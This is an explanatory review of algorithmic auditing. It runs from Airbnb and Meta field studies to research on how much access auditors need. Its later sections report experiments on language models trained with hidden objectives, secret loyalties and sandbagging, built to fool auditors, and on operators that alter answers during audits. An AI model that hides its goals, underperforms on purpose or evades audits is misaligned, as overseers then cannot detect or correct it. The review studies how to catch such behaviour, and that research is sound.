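### Airbnb with invented guests

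For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), Edelman, Luca and Svirsky messaged about 6,400 Airbnb hosts in five US cities in July 2015. They used 20 guest accounts, identical except for the name. Ten names were distinctively African-American and ten distinctively white, and no account had a photograph or reviews. Each host received one message, from an account chosen at random, asking whether the property was available on a weekend about eight weeks away.

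Hosts said yes to about 50% of the guests with white names and 42% of those with African-American names. The gap was about the same for cheap and expensive properties, and for hosts with one listing or several. It was much smaller among the 29% of hosts who had a recent review from a Black guest, although the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. This suggests that only some hosts discriminated. The names may also have signalled social class, which the experiment could not separate from race.

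The researchers had planned to collect about 10,000 responses so they could compare smaller groups of hosts, but Airbnb shut down their accounts. They had considered hiding their methods from the company and decided against it.

### Airbnb with real bookings

In 2020 Airbnb started Project Lighthouse to measure racial gaps in its own records. Civil rights and privacy groups helped develop the project, and outside experts commented on the method, but Airbnb's staff analyse the data, so this is not strictly a cooperative audit.

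*Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Airbnb finds out what race a host would perceive a guest to be. An outside partner, bound by a confidentiality agreement, looks at each guest's first name and profile photograph and records a perceived race. To prevent anyone from linking that label to an account, Airbnb first makes the booking records less exact. It groups similar guests and replaces their figures with averages, so that a guest with one rejection and another with two are both recorded as having 1.5. It removes guests who fit no group. If everyone in a group has the same perceived race, it changes one person's label at random.

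In Airbnb's simulations, anonymisation at moderate settings increased the smallest change an experiment could reliably detect by up to 20%. The altered race labels should also make measured gaps slightly smaller than the real ones. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes later checks on how well the anonymised figures track the originals. In its five-guest example, acceptance counts still match perfectly for the four guests who remain, but the correlation for rejections is only 0.58.

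Airbnb (2022) published its first results from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests made in 2021. Guests perceived to be white got the booking they asked for 94.1% of the time, compared with 91.4% for guests perceived to be Black.

### Why the two gaps differ

Most of Airbnb's reservation requests never reach a host for a decision. Guests who meet a host's conditions can use a feature called Instant Book, which confirms the reservation automatically. Every message in the field experiment, by contrast, asked a host to decide. Airbnb also published the share of requests made through Instant Book, so it is possible to estimate how often guests succeeded when a host did decide:

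Success when a host decides = (overall success − Instant Book share) ÷ (1 − Instant Book share)

For guests perceived to be Black, this is (91.4 − 60.7) ÷ 39.3, or 78.1%.

| | White guests | Black guests | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success for all requests, 2021 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 2.7 |
| Requests made through Instant Book, 2021 | 62.0% | 60.7% | 1.3 |
| Estimated success when a host decides, 2021 | 84.5% | 78.1% | 6.4 |
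| Hosts who said yes in the field experiment, 2015 | 50% | 42% | 8 |

The estimate assumes that every Instant Book request succeeds. If 1% of them failed in each group, the gap would still be about 6.4 points. The company's small gap is therefore compatible with the researchers' large one, because automatic approvals make the company's gap smaller.

The invented guests in 2015 were also asking about availability, whereas Airbnb counted people who had clicked "Reserve", which may be one reason its success rates are so much higher. Real guests can also build up reviews and choose which hosts to approach. Since 2018, hosts have seen a guest's photograph only after accepting a booking, but Airbnb's partner uses the photograph to assign race. A guest whom the partner labels Black may have a name that doesn't indicate race, which would make the measured gap smaller than the gap for guests with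 racially distinctive names.

The experiment isolates the effect of a guest's name on a host's decision, while Airbnb's figure describes what happened to real guests and may partly reflect differences other than race. Guests perceived to be Black were more likely to be new to the site, and even those who had travelled before were less likely to have a review.

Only someone with the booking records could have found that difference in reviews, or measured whether a remedy worked. Airbnb found that hiding photographs until hosts had accepted a booking had narrowed the gap by less than half a percentage point, about a fifth of its size at the time. Edelman and colleagues had suggested hiding names too, and in 2022 the company said it would assess the use of initials.

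By 2023 the gap had fallen to 1.4 points, with success rates of 96.2% for white guests and 94.8% for Black guests, according to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024). The company partly credits wider access to Instant Book and prompts that help hosts answer requests. The fall does not show that hosts discriminate less, because greater use of Instant Book could explain it. If 80% of requests in both groups had gone through Instant Book and hosts had behaved exactly as in 2021, the overall gap would have been about 1.3 points. The update doesn't report Instant Book requests separately from others. The relative gap in failure rates also narrowed less than the gap in points. Black guests' requests failed 46% more often than white guests' in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and 37% more often in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%).

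Outsiders cannot recalculate any of this, because Airbnb's system deletes the anonymised records after 30 days. They can only compare the company's publications. The web announcement of the 2021 results gives a success rate of 94.4% for Latino guests, while the full report gives 93.4%.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US election, researchers at Meta invited Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead a joint study of Facebook and Instagram. They assembled a team of academics, many with links to Social Science One. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the terms allowed Meta to reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final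 say over the text. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

The best-known experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen volunteers from the usual feed, which an algorithm orders, to one that showed the newest posts first. The team had predicted that this would reduce polarisation on political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The abstract of *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports large effects on what the volunteers saw, but no measurable change in their political attitudes. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*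 reports the same pattern across three experiments that each altered feeds for three months.

Later papers from the project also found no effects on attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment in which researchers removed political ads from people's feeds for six weeks before the election. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes one that removed about 70% of what volunteers saw from sources of repeated misinformation. The average user saw little from such sources anyway, so even a 70% cut removed few posts.

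### "Independence by permission"

The Meta 2020 US election research partnership had its own observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and did 41 interviews. Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but described it as "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for later partnerships. He gave several reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

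The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. They could choose among changes such as a chronological feed, but Meta did not let them design new feeds that would have required new engineering work. Meta's researchers also suggested finishing the on-platform experiments first, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. Wagner noted an innocent explanation, that experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several sources of data.

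Another problem was that the academics had to know what to ask for. One team wanted network data, which shows who is connected to whom, but understood that it was unavailable. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used it. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or whether staff answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, as former employees had suggested.

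Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". That fairly describes their control over the analysis and writing, but it leaves out the limits on which experiments they could run.

### The emergency changes to the feed

During the experiment, Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 of these "break-glass" changes, none of which Guess and colleagues reported. The control group therefore used an unusual version of the algorithm.

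Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news links and found that the share from untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

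To estimate roughly how much, suppose untrustworthy sources supplied 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed. The study's result implies about 59 in the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes had reduced that number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. But the reduction began around 3 November and covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Applying it to only those days gives about 68. On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown 22% to 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

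The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, so their results can be compared only approximately. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the effect of the emergency changes. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, goes further than their letter by attributing the whole reduction to those changes, but the figures do not establish this.

The timing of the changes is also uncertain. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Facebook stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud on 30 November, and in early December it stopped demoting posts that its software had classified as likely to be hateful or to incite violence. Both changes came before the experiment ended, so even the control group's feed changed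 during it. Congressional investigators received the full list with dates, but it is not public.

The dispute affects the findings on attitudes as well as exposure, because if the emergency feed was calmer than the usual one, switching it off would have removed less of whatever polarises people. *Science*, which had published the paper, printed an editorial alongside the letter to warn readers. Its editor, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The researchers stood by their results and pointed out that they had described them more cautiously than Meta had. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results.

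Meta replied that it had told the researchers about the changes at the time. If so, the researchers had information that the paper's readers lacked. The company also stood by Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, who had presented the studies as further evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond what the papers showed.

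Bagchi and colleagues worked without Meta's involvement, but they too depended on its data, using the Facebook link dataset under a data-sharing agreement. Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022, so an outsider could not repeat their check for a more recent election.

### Experiments on X without the company

Researchers have since altered people's feeds on X without the company's cooperation, because X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For You", and a chronological one, "Following". In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Philine Widmer of the Paris School of Economics and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to one or the other for seven weeks in 2023. The participants only had to keep to the setting they were given.

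People who moved from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one became more conservative in some of their opinions, including their views on the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

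Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 election campaign. As a page loaded, the extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

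| | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, 2023 | X, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's help | Yes | No | No |
| Length | Three months | Seven weeks | Ten days |
| What changed | Algorithm switched off | Algorithm switched on or off | Hostile posts moved up or down |
| Effect on political attitudes | None detected | Some views more conservative when switched on; no comparable effect when switched off | Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points |

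Where the first two experiments made the same change, switching off an algorithm that people were used to, they got much the same result. Neither detected an effect on hostility between parties. The change that had an effect on X was introducing the algorithm to people who had been using a chronological feed, which Meta's study did not test. Those people may also be unusual, since X shows new users the algorithmic feed by default. The results are therefore not simply a contrast between a company-approved study that found nothing and independent ones that found harm, although PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) notes that Widmer's team did want independence from the platform.

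The browser extension, by contrast, let outsiders test a new way of ranking posts, the kind of experiment Meta had ruled out. But the extension worked only in a web browser on a computer, so it could not change what people saw in the phone app, and a ten-day experiment can't show whether the change in feelings lasts.

Independent researchers also face the problem that Bagchi and colleagues identified. X can change its algorithm during an experiment, as Meta did, and researchers with no contact at the company are less likely to hear about it.

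### Welfare-fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom based in the Netherlands, requested the model under freedom-of-information law and eventually obtained it and its training data. It published the results with WIRED in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

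The model used 315 pieces of information about each person and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. Because the journalists could run it themselves, they could do unlimited paired tests on invented people without the city detecting the tests. Women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch tended to receive higher scores. However, the training data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, so the journalists could not use it to show how often the model would have been wrong about everyone else.

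Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, which assessed new welfare applications and flagged some for closer review. The model used 15 characteristics and left out sex, nationality and postcode. The city consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, tested the model for bias, and gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw access to its work. Their account is *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

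The first version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap largely disappeared in tests. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women more often than men. It also flagged more people than the city's caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation, and Amsterdam abandoned the project.

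The pilot results were the most valuable thing Amsterdam shared. An auditor with only the model and its training data, as in Rotterdam, could have confirmed that the reweighting worked on that data and reported that the bias was fixed. But reweighting adjusts a model to the cases in its training data, about 3,400 in Amsterdam, and new applicants may differ from them. The pilot was also small, with 1,600 applications, so its error rates for particular groups are uncertain, but it showed that the earlier correction had not carried over reliably. The pymetrics audit had a gap similar to Rotterdam's, since its tests covered past players and not later applicants.

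### Which differences come from access

Access explains little of the disagreement between the main results. The Airbnb studies found different gaps mainly because one measured only hosts' decisions and the other included automatic approvals. The six years between them and the different mix of guests probably explain some of the rest. The feed experiments differ in the change tested, the platform and the year. Rotterdam scored people already on welfare, while Amsterdam scored new applicants with a different model, so differences in which groups fared worse under each model cannot be attributed to how the journalists got their information.

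Access determined which questions the investigators could answer. With Airbnb's records, they could identify the shortage of reviews and measure the effect of hiding photographs, which they could not do with invented guests. Amsterdam's pilot data showed that a correction had failed in use. Cooperation could also narrow the questions, as when Meta ruled out new kinds of feed. In two cases the operator's actions affected the evidence. Airbnb closed the researchers' accounts, leaving them with too few responses for some comparisons, and Meta changed the feed that its academic partners were using as their baseline.

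## Experiments and theory on how much access an audit needs

Experiments can isolate the effect of access better than comparisons of real audits. Researchers build a system with a known fault, or use one whose correct answers they know, and measure how well an auditor does with different kinds of access. Other researchers have worked out mathematically what an auditor can conclude if the operator may behave differently during an audit.

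### The case against black-box audits

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the first full case that querying a system from outside is not enough for a rigorous audit. They listed the techniques that each kind of access allows.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Run test sets; search for inputs that make the system fail |
| Probabilities behind each output | Guide that search by how close the system comes to failing |
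| Weights, activations and gradients | Search much faster; disturb the model's internal values; study how it reaches an answer |
| The ability to train the model further | Look for dormant abilities that the developer tried to remove |
| Data, code and documents | Trace faults to their source; design tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

Gradients measure how a small change to an input would change the output. They let an auditor work towards an input that causes a failure instead of searching mostly by trial and error. Casper and colleagues add that the auditor doesn't need a copy of the model for any of this. If the developer runs the auditor's analyses on its own servers, the auditor has what they call "de facto white-box" access.

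Their argument matters most for audits that find nothing. An auditor needs only one harmful answer to show that a system can give them, but can't rule them out with any finite number of harmless ones. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of passing (0.9997 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.05). At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day. Even this limit holds only if the auditor's requests resemble those of real users. Some faults appear only with rare inputs that an auditor may never think to try.

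Casper and colleagues use the example of a language model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect examples of answers that aren't tailored. Access to the model's activations also lets the auditor check whether they contain information about the user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers. Failing to find such a classifier is therefore better evidence than a collection of untailored answers, though not proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

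Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, accept that queries are an inefficient way to examine a model, but point out that auditors rarely choose to be limited to them. They also see drawbacks to deeper access. A method that uses only queries works on any system, whereas one that uses a model's internals has to fit that model and may need rebuilding when the operator changes the system. Each additional piece of information the auditor relies on also gives the operator another opportunity to mislead.

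Casper and colleagues reviewed techniques but did not measure how much each one improves an audit. Several later experiments have measured this, with mixed results.

### Planted errors in clinical models

Queries alone can be nearly enough to audit a small model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. The models used 25 facts about each patient to predict either death or a combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. They then made 24 altered copies, each with one planted error. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in predicted risk at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke began.

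OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only request predictions from them, and its instructions did not mention planted errors. In the 72 runs on the 24 models with a planted error, it found the error 69 times (96%). A conventional program found all 24 errors, but Liu and Yang had written it knowing which kinds of error to look for.

GPT-6 Astra also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of these were real irregularities that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that wasn't in the model.

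The planted errors were large. The subgroup errors cut the predicted odds of a bad outcome by almost two-thirds for 6% to 13% of patients, so a predicted risk of 50% became 27%. Smaller errors would presumably be harder to find. Liu and Yang revealed the weights of only two models, neither of which had a planted error. GPT-6 Astra described those two about equally well with and without the weights, but the comparison does not show whether weights help an auditor find errors.

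The auditor had no outcome data, so it could recognise an error only if the model contradicted medical knowledge. The auditor also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models. Only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied all three resources together. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, and trained it to do the audit with the information available at each level of access. At the lowest level, the probe received only the audited model's output. Higher levels added the score or probabilities behind the output, and then the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation), starting with the one nearest the output. They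 also varied the number of queries and, to represent computing power, the size of the probe.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the operator return the model's response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small simulated classifiers | 1,500 small simulated classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
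| Most queries allowed | 100 for each estimate | 1,400 for each model | 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | One hidden layer |

Access reduced the average error in estimating the fairness gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. With a reasonably large probe, additional queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs already has the information needed to estimate it.

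Results differed for substituted answers, where a dishonest operator receives a query about one person and returns the model's response to another, chosen so that the yes-or-no prediction is reversed. With only the prediction, the probe's AUC stayed near 0.50 however many queries it had. A "yes" alone doesn't indicate whether the model would have returned that answer for that person. The score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUC, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the layer nearest the input 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains details of the input that later layers discard, which makes a mismatch with the query easier to detect.

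Even with every layer, the AUC averaged only about 0.69, although that average includes auditors with very few queries or very small probes. The simulated operator substituted another person's data but passed on the model's real internal values for that person. Goyal and colleagues suggest that faking several layers convincingly would be harder than changing an output, but they did not test an operator that tried to fake them.

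For lie detection, the researchers used existing transcripts in which language models judged whether simple statements were true. They counted a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not those instructions.

With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the AUC was 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output, it was 0.92, and with that layer and 3,000 transcripts it was 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. If that held more widely, a developer could give auditors most of the benefit by sharing one layer's activations and keeping the rest of the model private. But the models differed. From the reply text alone, the AUC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model. For Mistral's model, deeper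 layers continued to help, and more transcripts could make up for missing layers.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With all the transcripts and every layer, the AUC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. For lies in which the model gives a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the AUC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. When the probes had access to hidden layers, more training transcripts slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have partly learned to recognise that someone had told the model to lie. The figures of 0.90 and 0.92 therefore apply only to an auditor who already has labelled examples of the same kind of lie, and developers and regulators are most worried about lies for which nobody has such examples.

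The first two tasks also used simulated data and very small models with five inputs each. They show why access matters for one question and not for another, but the amounts may be quite different for a commercial system. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights, training data or documents, or let the auditor choose each query based on earlier answers. Their charts of how one resource can replace another show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so they somewhat overstate what an auditor would achieve with that probe.

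### Which shared records support a sound audit

An operator that won't open its model may still share records, often after removing or altering some of them to protect privacy. *Access Denied* examines how such changes affect an audit. Its three researchers at the University of Oxford trained models to predict reoffending among 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and public health coverage among 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They audited the models by measuring the gap between racial groups, then repeated the audit with degraded data and checked whether the estimates stayed within the range that the full data gave.

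| What the auditor receives | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Totals for each group, with random noise | Rarely misleading with more than 5,000 people, even under strong privacy protection |
| A small sample of individual records | With a true gap of 7 points, over 10% of estimates from 1,000 people, and 25% of those from 500, pointed to the wrong group |
| Records with some inputs removed | Unreliable after the loss of the two or three least important inputs for health coverage, or five to seven for reoffending |
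| Records with 1% of key values missing for one group | 28% of estimates fell outside the expected range |
| Synthetic records, which imitate the real ones | At least 92% of estimates fell outside the expected range |

The totals stay fairly accurate because the noise is small relative to large counts, as with the widely shared links in Facebook's dataset. This kind of privacy protection has a setting called ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means more noise. The standard deviation of the noise in these simulations is √2 ÷ ε, or about three people at an ε of 0.5 and 28 at 0.05.

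Totals can also be enough to act on. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals to compare past decisions by the tax authority's childcare-benefit fraud model. Its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But an auditor can't tell from totals alone why a model treats groups differently, and an auditor who has only totals by sex can't examine age or income.

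If the operator shares records without the model's predictions, the auditor can try to rebuild the model. In the simulations this worked about as well for a given number of people, but the auditor needed many more records because most went into training the copy. For reoffending, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records than the original sample contained to get at least 90% of estimates within the expected range. The researchers also assumed that the auditor knew the type of model and its settings, which an uncooperative operator is unlikely to reveal.

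Synthetic data was the worst option. It understated every gap between groups, and data generated with PrivBayes, a well-known method, always made the groups look equal. The researchers created the largest gaps artificially, by moving 95% of people with a positive prediction into the disadvantaged group, so the size of those errors may not be typical. But synthetic data also understated the smaller gaps the models originally had. An operator that offers synthetic records, perhaps with good intentions, may therefore be offering an audit that will almost certainly clear it.

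In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, their own summary of the research, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) conclude that people should take disparities found with imperfect data seriously, because incomplete data hides disparities more often than it exaggerates them. This conclusion is reasonable for removed inputs and synthetic records. It is less safe for small samples, which err in both directions, or for values missing mainly from one group, which made fair models look unfair. They recommend that organisations at least publish totals, and also give auditors secure access to complete individual records.

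### Searching for hidden objectives

Researchers have tested audits of language models with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to discover it. Goyal and colleagues report that in a game run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. The first team had both, so the result does not show whether it needed the weights, the data or both. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that query-only audits mostly missed a loyalty they had hidden in a model, while checks of its training data could detect it.

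A larger test seems to suggest the opposite. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to admit to it. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

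The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that used another AI model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue. That tool doesn't need access to the audited model's internals. Tools that did use the internals did worse than the best query-based tools, and one that tried to push the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

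These figures do not refute Casper and colleagues, because the experiment measured only what this investigator could do with white-box tools. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the researchers found that it often failed to use a tool enough or to draw the right conclusion from the evidence the tool produced. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. None of the tools gave the investigator the training data. The best query-based tool had the audited model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which public chatbot users generally can't do. An auditor with only a public chat window would have been closer to the 35.5%.

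The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had created the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned the behaviour from examples and received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A developer auditing a real model would not know which of these cases the model resembled, if either.

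In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could tell when a model was hiding its abilities, known as sandbagging. Their game, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic, used five models. Two performed worse than they could on certain tests. The other three, included to measure false alarms, were harmless but had odd habits that might attract suspicion.

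For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could query the models and inspect their activations. They classified one model correctly, missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would have on average.

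Training access was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. When the auditors trained each sandbagging model on a single correct example from a test, it regained its full ability on that test. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often such audits fail. The team that built the sandbagging models had trained them to fool auditors, which may make them harder to detect than a model that learned to sandbag by accident.

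### Operators that answer differently during an audit

Most of these experiments assume that the auditor examines the same system that everyone else uses. That assumption failed with Volkswagen's emissions software, and again when Meta staff cleaned up the searches that regulators were using to look for scam ads. Theorists have asked what an audit can still establish if the operator knows which queries are the auditor's and is willing to change its answers.

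An auditor who can only send queries can establish very little. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, later revised) that an auditor whose only source is the operator's own audit interface cannot detect answers altered to meet a fairness threshold, however many queries they send. The auditor can't tell whether the service itself meets the standard, only that the interface does.

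A provider can also pass an audit by altering very few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an audit of 400 cases, 200 from each of two groups, in which the gap between approval rates is one percentage point over the limit. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a point (1 ÷ 200), so two changed answers are enough to pass.

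A less pessimistic theory assumes that the operator answers honestly during the audit but may replace the model afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers to the audit's queries, because the auditor could repeat them. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the operator's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing queries protects the auditor better than picking them at random.

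Suppose 10,000 people might apply for a loan, half from each of two groups. The auditor asks about 500 people in each group, and the model approves 250 of each 500. The operator has to keep those 1,000 answers but can change the other 9,000. Each group's approval rate could then end up anywhere between 5% and 95%, whichever 1,000 people the auditor chose. The operator cannot change a simple model's answers so freely, and an auditor who knows which type of model the operator uses can use that limit. Large modern models come much closer to the worst case.

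To regain some assurance, the auditor needs information the operator does not control. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor who knows the correct answers to a set of cases. An operator that changes its answers to make two groups look equal will usually get more of these cases wrong. If the error rate is too high for an honest model, the auditor can conclude that the operator has probably altered its answers.

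This method works only if the auditor keeps the cases private. If the operator knows them, it can find answers that look both fair and accurate. The researchers prove that such answers always exist under their assumptions, including that the honest model is reasonably accurate on the auditor's cases. A small manipulation can also remain hidden among the errors that any honest model makes, so the method limits but does not eliminate the unfairness an operator can conceal.

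A second source of the system's real answers can do the same job. Researchers found during the 2024 European Parliament elections that data from TikTok's official research interface did not match what the public interface showed, which they could not have noticed from the official data alone. The second source can be imperfect, provided the auditor knows roughly how often it disagrees with an honest operator. If the auditor's matching method is right with probability p, and the operator has altered a share γ of the answers, the expected rate of mismatches is:

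mismatch rate = γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p)

In an experiment on a standard dataset of adults' incomes, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues used a method that was 94.2% accurate. For an honest operator, γ is zero and the mismatch rate is 5.8%, or about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. If the operator altered 10% of the answers, the rate would be 14.6%, or about 19 mismatches. An auditor who raised the alarm at 13 or more mismatches would catch this operator about 94% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one about 3% of the time. If the operator altered only 5%, the auditor would catch it just over half the time. In the experiment itself, 127 comparisons out of 750 queries gave a 70% chance of detection.

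The auditor has to measure the accuracy of the matching method independently, because an operator that supplies the figure can overstate the number of innocent mismatches and hide its changes among them. Fake accounts and donated data, which auditors usually use when an operator refuses to help, could therefore be just as useful for checking an operator that cooperates.

The auditor can also hide which answers it checks. In a method proposed by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, the operator has to answer a much larger set of cases than the auditor will use. The auditor then looks up some of the answers with a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval, which keeps the operator from learning which ones. To be confident of passing, an operator has to alter many more answers across the whole set.

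The more answers an operator alters, the easier it is to detect the changes. If the auditor already knows the true answers to k of the cases, and the operator can't tell which they are, the chance of catching at least one alteration is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, where s is the share of answers that the operator has changed. With 20 known answers, the chance is about 10% when the operator changes two answers in 400. It would be 88% if the operator had to change 40 in 400. The known answers have to come from an independent source, such as the public version of the service. The method also requires a regulator with the power to make the operator take part, but it adds little computation. Alternatives include mathematical proofs that an operator has applied a particular model, which can require heavy computation, and secure chips, which require trust in the manufacturer.

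An operator that hands over data can still mislead an auditor. Le Merrer and Tredan describe an earlier proof that an operator can select a sample of its records that passes a fairness test and that the auditor cannot distinguish from a random sample, even if the auditor knows what the full data looks like. They conclude that auditors should assume as little as possible about a system, and that someone must be able to verify what the operator discloses, for example through legal powers to obtain data from its servers.

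## What the law permits auditors and requires of operators

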